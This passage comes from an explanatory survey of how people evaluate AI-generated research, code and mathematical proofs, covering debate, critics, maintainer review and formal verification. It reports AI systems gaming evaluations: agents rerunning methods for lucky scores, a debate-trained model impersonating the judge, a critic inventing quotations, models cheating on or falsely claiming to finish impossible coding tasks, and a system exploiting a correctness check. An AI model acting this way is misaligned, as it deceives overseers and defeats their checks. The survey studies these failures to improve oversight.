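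An AI monitor searched the records for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods that the researchers reported as best. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cases, so it could have missed tricks that it doesn't classify as cheating.

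The last test came closer to having a model supervise a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising its data against the same audit, so the result needs to be confirmed with a different audit.

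### Giving the evaluator help

Developers can help the evaluator judge the difficult work itself instead of relying on transfer. AI researchers call this *scalable oversight*. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes one technique, *decomposition*, in which a person splits a hard task into parts that each take a manageable time. Carlsmith doubts this is enough for very difficult research. He thinks even a giant team of average crowd workers would be badly placed to judge new work in string theory, however many parts someone split it into.

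Another technique is to add an AI *critic*, which points out possible flaws for the evaluator to check. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip but can't get a short proof that a proposed route is the shortest. If the critic earns a reward for finding a shorter route, the driver only has to add up and compare the distances of the two routes. If the critic is good enough to find any shorter route that exists, and it finds none, the driver can accept the proposed route.

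In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and compared it with NP, where the judge checks a single certificate. In a debate about a question q, the two sides take turns to make statements x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and the judge then applies a fast checking procedure H to all of them. The first side can be sure of winning exactly when

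∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) accepts.

This means that the first side can open with a statement that leaves it a working answer to any reply, and so on to the end. If the number of turns may grow as a fixed power of the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP. One example of a problem in PSPACE is deciding who should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The two sides can settle this by playing the game, and the judge only needs to know the rules.

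The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem in this class, the number of places in the transcript that the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a debate in which the side with the right answer can win with limited computing. A dishonest side could still give a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with this by having the second system estimate how likely each step is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the flaw.

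These results also assume that the judge decides the last small question correctly. Debate can extend a sound criterion to a much larger problem, but it can't supply a missing one, as in Wentworth's search for the best refrigerator.

### A debate step by step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. The same model played two roles, called Alice and Bob:

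1. Alice receives a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in an answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads everything and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in Alice's favour, and Bob's reward is 1 − r.
5. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward in each role.

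The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. When they left Bob out, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of Alice's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob included, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

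Two percentage points is a small gain. The stability matters more, because developers without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The experiment also shows that a judge can help train a model to outperform the judge itself, since the judge could solve only about 67% of the problems on its own.

Debate needed careful limits to work. When critiques could be any length, Bob, the critic, wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques over a set length of at most 150 words, although this can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. With a weaker judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

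### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied critics without any training. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged it. In the comparison condition, the strong model argued for its answer with no critic. The last column gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts right and wrong answers equally.

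| Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The critic helped three pairs and made no clear difference to the other two. Using a stronger model as the critic isn't enough, as the second and third rows show. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of cases without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion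 instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions with few resources before relying on a critic.

Where critics helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. This is useful for training but not enough for finding rare work. If 1% of outputs are excellent and a judge accepts every excellent one, cutting its false positive rate from 20% to 10% raises the share of accepted outputs that are excellent only from about 5% to 9%.

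People may benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics, chosen so that about half the participants would start with a false belief. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one statement, accuracy didn't improve.

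The final figure is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transferred to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% on those questions could easily be due to chance. AI judges started much higher. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Groups of people did better when they used weighted voting, reaching 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in groups of similar judges, minority members who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. The opposite happened in diverse groups.

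### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, who helped to invent debate, argue that neither generalisation nor aided judgement is ready for the hardest parts of alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research and people use the results to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. Even if no agent sabotages the work, they argue, its remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice.

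Training can leave errors that reviewers are less likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or about 87% overall. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 4.5 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones are left. The work now has far fewer errors, but the same reviewers would catch only about 38% of those that remain.

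Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons why errors may be harder to find in AI-made research than in human research. AI agents make mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. Agents with the same training tend to share errors, so their agreement is less informative. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may rush, and people may be unable to follow some of their arguments.

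Correct research can mislead too. Ten papers might each suggest that a new model is safe, but if they all depend on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, together they may be little stronger as evidence than one paper. Debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine such correlated evidence. Splitting up a fuzzy question also often leaves smaller fuzzy questions, such as how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another.

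*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes are safe to check. Nobody can release a possibly dangerous AI system just to find out whether the safety research was right. In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers miss. For example, a failed replication can correct reviewers who wrongly hailed an AI-written biology paper as excellent. But errors can collect in reviewers' blind spots in any field that trains AI systems on reviewers' approval.

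Direct evidence for the effect is limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that models sometimes aim for approval rather than correctness, but they count only cheating that somebody caught.

### The more hopeful replies

Carlsmith replies that evaluators don't need to judge superhuman research at first. AI systems that match the best human experts would already speed up alignment research enormously, and experts are used to judging work at that level. He would automate empirical research first, since experiments can test it, and then use the automated research to run many studies on how to evaluate conceptual work. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because they need it to automate many other valuable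 tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that experiments are easier to judge, but they think that apparently crisp work involves fuzzy decisions throughout. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith's first stage would therefore need some of the judgement that he hopes to use it to develop.

Leike, one of the researchers on Anthropic's April experiment, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he was optimistic because evaluation is easier than generation. He gave the same reason in his case for delegating research. Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train AI systems to evaluate fuzzier work. These methods would need to transfer widely, but so far even the best one lost half its score between chat and code.

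Chen and colleagues respond directly to Bowkis and colleagues. In their experiment, benchmarks decided whether a fix worked, so flawed human judgement couldn't let errors through at that stage. People still chose the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

Researchers could test some of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, so that researchers can use the experts' answers to measure how much a method helps the non-experts. Carro and colleagues did something similar for factual claims. To test whether non-experts can recognise excellent work with AI help, researchers could ask them to pick out a field's best papers, provided specialists can agree on which those are.

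## Code: passing the tests and being worth merging

People judging code have an advantage over people judging research papers because they can run the code. A *software test* runs a program on an input and compares the result with the expected one. A computer can easily repeat thousands of tests, so developers use them to train AI models and to choose among the models' attempts. But a test shows only what the program does on that input and, if someone times it, how long it takes. Developers also care whether other people can read and change the code, whether it suits the rest of the project, and whether it is safe on untested inputs.

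### Two ways to remove duplicates

Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that removes repeated items from a list and keeps the others in order. One AI attempt is:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

Another is:

```python
def unique(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
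```

Both functions pass the developer's three tests, which are an empty list, [3, 1, 3] and ["a", "a"]. But the longer one compares each item with every item it has kept so far, so a list of n different items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For a million different items, that is about 500 billion comparisons, or nearly three hours at 50 million a second. The shorter one uses a dictionary, which takes about the same time to look up an item however many it holds, so it finishes in a fraction of a second and is far better for a company with a million customer numbers to clean up.

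The shorter function could be the wrong choice in another project. Some types of item, including lists, can't be keys in a Python dictionary, so the shorter function stops with an error if the items are themselves lists, while the longer one still works. The three tests don't reveal either problem, and a function that only stored the three expected answers would pass them too.

More tests would help, but someone has to think of them. Random inputs are a weak substitute when faults are rare. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a set of 1,000 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time.

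Some flaws in code never change its output, so no test of the output can catch them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in the appendix to its study of AI-written code, *Research Update* (2025). An AI agent wrote a function for cutting a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The function adds one to a count that can't be negative, then checks whether the total is zero. A person reading the function can see that this check never succeeds, so the code that depends on it never runs and only wastes the time of whoever maintains it.

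### What maintainers would merge

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code. The project's *maintainers* review it and, if satisfied, merge it into the main version. METR has twice compared whether code meets this standard with whether it passes automatic tests.

In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Human developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task and had written tests that Claude couldn't see. Claude's attempts passed those tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed attempts at 15 of the tasks by hand and found none ready to merge.

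Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. Apart from faults in the main function, these problems were about as common in the attempts that failed. This suggests that passing the tests is weak evidence of a program's quality in other respects, though four programs are too few to be sure. The passing attempts were still useful, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took.

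METR staff were the reviewers in that study. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The changes came from five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed 95 of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been one of the most common problems in the earlier study.

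The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

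The human standard is noisy, as maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that had previously been accepted into their own projects. Much of this disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. But when METR counted every AI-written change that reached this 80% level as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so finishing touches can't explain most of the gap. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the original fault.

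Maintainers would merge only about half of the changes that pass these tests, and the standard for an excellent program is higher still. Generating attempts until one passes doesn't solve this, because of the limit on resampling with an imperfect test. Someone still has to read the programs that pass, or use another evaluator that detects different faults.

Tests can also reject good programs. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than any working solution. This could matter a great deal when searching for excellent code, because it is more likely than ordinary code to solve a problem in an unexpected way. METR found little sign of this problem when its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests. The changes covered 27 faults, and the maintainers found valid solutions to only one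 of them. However, people had already screened the tests in SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair ones, and 31 fairly ordinary changes may not have included any unusual solutions.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, and each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. The lack of feedback makes the comparison with human developers uneven, but the test is fair for best-of-n selection, which also gives the system no feedback.

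### Newer models and tasks without a score

The models in both studies are now old. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, that AI models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeeded half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

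METR also tried tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Either the bar was lower than practical usefulness or the summary has simplified one of the findings. In another task, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

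Models have improved on both checkable and less checkable tasks, but the evidence is much better for the checkable ones. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on the others will remain hard to establish. Nobody seems to have repeated the maintainer study with the latest models, whose changes may well be easier to merge. A higher merge rate still wouldn't show whether maintainers can tell an excellent change from an adequate one, because they can merge both.

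### When speed is the measure

Exceptional code is easiest to find in performance optimisation, which means making a program faster without changing its results. The evaluator can time two programs on the same computer and see how much faster one is. Timing can also measure improvements beyond "good enough", even when both programs pass the same tests.

METR used this advantage to compare two AI models as assistants in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). In a pilot, it randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them up to eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If the task had been to improve the script's design, the researchers would first have had to agree on how to score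 it.

Timing noise is usually small compared with an exceptional result. If repeated timings of a program vary with a standard deviation of 2%, and a system produces 1,000 equally fast programs, the optimizer's curse will make the one with the best time look about 6.5% (3.24 standard deviations) faster than it is. A record that beats the old one by 5% may therefore be luck, and the developer should time it again. Luck almost certainly doesn't explain a program that runs in half the time, though the system may have cheated to get that result.

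In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an AI system that rewrote common machine-learning operations for graphics chips, and reported that some ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon ran the published code, and one found that a program reported to be much faster was about three times slower than the ordinary version. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that, in some cases, let programs avoid the correctness check.

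A program that skips the calculation can be extremely fast, so a speed record depends as much on checking the results as on timing the program. Outsiders found the problem by rerunning the code in a different setting, where the exploit no longer worked. Before announcing a record, evaluators can do the same with a separate test program and inputs that the AI system has never had access to.

Developers can also work out how fast a program could be. If a program has to read 8 gigabytes from memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second, it needs at least 4 milliseconds. A reported time of 1 millisecond then points to a mistake in the measurement, or to a program that doesn't read all its data. If the program takes 5 milliseconds, the developer knows that further attempts can't make it much faster. Few other qualities of a program have a limit this easy to calculate.

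### More code than people can review

When measurements can't determine the quality of code, projects rely on people to read it, but AI systems can write code much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

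| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target, although AI may not be the only cause. By comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1.5 times. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

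Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. An excellent change and a barely acceptable one look the same in these records if both get a silent approval.

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo a merged change, usually because it caused trouble, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a large increase in changes that broke things quickly and obviously.

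An unchanged revert rate is weak evidence that the average change was as good as before. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, giving a revert rate of 2%. If 8% are faulty and developers catch only a quarter, the rate is still 2%. The study by He and colleagues doesn't report that this happened, but it found that written comments from human reviewers became about half as common, so people may have noticed faults less often. The researchers also warn that reverts and early bug fixes miss many defects, as well as code that is hard to maintain.

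A revert rate is even less useful for measuring excellence. If a slow function for removing duplicates works on a company's short lists, nobody reverts it or records that a better version was available.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied how much finished software is released by developers who use AI. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, summarises their May working paper on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site. With autonomous AI agents, developers produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, or about seven times as many lines per release. The MIT Sloan School of Management's September account, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, gives a rise of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases. The two accounts measure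 activity differently, but in both, releases grew far less than coding activity.

Hyrax concludes that review is the bottleneck. The results of He et al. make that plausible, but the gap has other possible causes. Developers may put more changes into each release, write longer programs than they need, or start projects that nobody needs. MIT Sloan also reports that downloads didn't rise to match, which suggests that some of the extra software mattered little to anyone except the people who wrote it, a problem that faster review wouldn't fix.

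### Proving what a program can't do

A machine-checked proof can replace some of this reading. The author states a property of the program in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms, step by step, that it holds for every input the statement covers. Tests can't do this for most programs, because even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, more than any computer could try.

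Formal proofs about code used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found in the code.

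One of the libraries is for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is far stronger than passing a million tests, because it covers every input within the limit. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers.

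Somebody therefore has to decide whether the proved property is the one users need. Suppose the developer of the function for removing duplicates asks for a proof that the result never contains the same item twice. A function that always returns an empty list has this property. The developer can add that the result must contain exactly the items that appear in the original list, but a function that also sorts them would still qualify. Requiring the items to stay in order of first appearance rules that out.

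Both original functions meet all three conditions for a list of customer numbers, including the one that takes three hours. The developer could add a limit on the number of steps, but only after realising that speed mattered. The proof saves a great deal of work, because three conditions are much easier to read than a large program. It also makes any mistake in the conditions more serious, because the checker will accept every program that satisfies them. Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they translate a theorem into a formal language.

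## Mathematics: correct proofs and important ones

Both people and AI systems write most of their proofs in ordinary language. A computer can't run such a proof, so a specialist has to check whether each step follows from the ones before. Academic mathematicians set up First Proof to find out how often AI-written proofs pass this check. It uses problems whose solutions its contributors have found but not yet published, so no AI system can have read the answers.

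First Proof released its first batch of ten problems in February 2026, let anyone try them for a week and then published the solutions. Participants ran their own systems and discussed the results online. Nobody verified that the systems had worked without human help or formally graded the answers, so the batch produced many proofs but no reliable success rate. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

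### Thirty-nine proofs and thirty referees

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the tests for the second batch themselves and reported them in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). The ten problems came from fields such as computability theory, geometry and probability, and each had a human proof of at most eight pages. The team tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. They also tested three *harnesses*, which are programs that call AI models many times to plan, write and check an answer. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. A technical fault left one harness without a solution to one problem, so there were 39 solutions in total.

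Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions, without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three specialists read each solution. Referees classed a revision as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without their checking the correction. Solutions that needed only minor revisions passed.

The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, and both ratings counted as passes. They rated three as needing major revisions and rejected 19. The 17 passes covered seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, produced six passes in nine attempts. ChatGPT and a harness from UCLA produced five each, and a Princeton harness that had software faults produced one.

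Referees often found that a system had explained the routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. On a problem by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that would settle the question at once, but the Guth paper it cited contains no such theorem. On a probability problem, two systems relied on lemmas that don't appear in the papers they cited. A referee with little time would therefore do well to start with the hardest step.

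Problem 5, on a randomly disturbed heat equation, shows the results at their best and worst. Three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil solved it for $313 with a new argument that proved a stronger intermediate result than the human proof, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, also submitted a proof presented as complete. But that proof cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when the theorem holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning that there can be exceptions with total probability zero. The mistake came at the step labelled as the key point in ChatGPT's own text, and the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding it.

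A problem's difficulty for people was a poor guide to which solutions needed the closest reading. Two systems solved a lattice theory problem that came out of four to five months of human work, but none solved Guth's problem, which had taken him about two weeks at a third of his time.

### How far the referees agreed

In their summaries, the editors mention a split verdict on only two solutions. One was between essentially flawless and minor revisions, and the other between major revisions and rejection. Going by these summaries, the referees never disagreed about whether a solution should pass. Two referees who each passed 44% of solutions at random would agree about half the time. The referees met in person and could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics, which may have raised their agreement somewhat. Even so, it is much higher than the 77% agreement between the two NeurIPS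 committees.

The referees' agreement was mostly about correctness, because the rules put any comprehensible, correct proof in the top two grades, however bad its writing or citations. One passing solution adapted a published paper line by line in places, even copying labels from its diagrams, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected that solution immediately. The referees disagreed about which of the four correct solutions to a topology problem was written most like a mathematician's.

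Passing is also weak evidence of importance. The probability problem's contributors described their key observation as more of "a nice note" than a breakthrough, and Problem 8's contributors called theirs an interesting technical proposition. An eight-page limit tends to select problems of this size.

Refereeing took about 60 expert-days, or one and a half for each solution. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost $117 to produce.

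### Penalties for wrong proofs

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch, with human proofs of up to 12 pages, on 14 October. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, points out that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should submit a proof only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

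*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists how many solutions scored at least 0.5, the threshold for a correct answer:

| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
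| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted nothing for five of the ten problems, but only three of its five submissions were correct. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, including the five Siege skipped. MerLean did worse than the model it was built on, so building a more complex system around a model doesn't guarantee better proofs.

According to the survey, the two batches should not be pooled, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The newer systems were still clearly strong, and GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost only $36. Writing and citation remained weaker than correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

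### Sifting 700 Erdős problems

First Proof's referees knew that each problem was new and soundly worded. People who search for AI proofs of open problems have to establish both for themselves. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) records what that involves.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave the 700 still marked "open" to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia includes an AI verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary language. People then graded the answers that the verifier accepted.

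| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and answering the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |
| Apparently new and settling a whole problem | 2 |

The AI verifier saved a lot of reading, but only 6.5% of the 200 gradable answers were correct in the sense that mattered. The verifier's recall is unknown because the team graded only the answers it let through, so the other 488 could include good proofs.

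Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved the wrong problem. In most of these cases, Aletheia used a different definition of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Sometimes the problem was worded incorrectly. For Problem 75, Aletheia solved a non-trivial question exactly as Erdős had written it in a paper, but outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated the question he intended.

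Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had identified five of these solutions itself and apparently rediscovered the other three. "Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. The answer to Problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they were answering Erdős. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school Olympiad team.

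The literature search took longer than any other stage, including checking the proofs. At one point the team had nine apparently new solutions, but outside experts and further searching reduced the number to five. By November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey of AI results, credited the study with four.

Feng and colleagues think that none of the five is substantial enough for a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of graduate exercises. The best, a solution to Problem 1051, is of mild wider interest and led to a paper that generalised it. They suspect that the problems AI solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That would also explain why so many of these problems already had forgotten solutions, which nobody had thought worth announcing.

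### What a proof checker does

The 137 wrong answers are the easiest to eliminate, because a proof checker can do it without a human reader. Lean, the language that most of these projects use, treats a mathematical statement as a description of a type of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules to check whether the object fits the description. A human or AI can find the proof by any method, since the kernel checks only the finished proof.

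A user still has to look for gaps that Lean permits. An author can leave a placeholder for a missing step or add an assumption as an axiom. Lean can list the assumptions a finished proof depends on, and if the list contains only the standard ones, the statement is proved.

Whether it is the intended statement is another matter. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might translate it into Lean like this:

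```lean
def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q
```

The translation leaves out "greater than 2". The number 2 is even and isn't the sum of two primes, so Lean would accept a one-line disproof that doesn't address Goldbach's question. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

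An AI system that tries thousands of problems is likely to find such mistakes, because they are usually easier to exploit than the real problems are to solve. Suppose that 5% of formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy, and that the system can solve 2.5% of the rest. About two-thirds of its formally correct results will then be solutions to misstated problems. The search as a whole therefore has a high false positive rate, even though the checker almost never accepts an invalid proof.

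Checking a statement is much less work than checking a proof. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved a theorem about the Riemann zeta function in a 199-page paper. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition of the function from Lean's standard library. A specialist who reads those nine lines and trusts the library can know that the theorem is true without reading the 199 pages. This saves less work when a theorem is about new objects, because the reader also has to check their definitions.

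In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used formal search to resolve nine of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and to prove 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Feng and colleagues chose ordinary language partly because mathematicians had formalised so little of the research literature that a formal system would have few known theorems to build on. That obstacle is shrinking. In November, Quanta Magazine's column on AI and mathematics, *Transformation*, reported that AI's ability to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones is changing the field.

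But no proof checker can search old journals for an earlier solution, or tell anyone whether a theorem matters.

### Hundreds of results in one day

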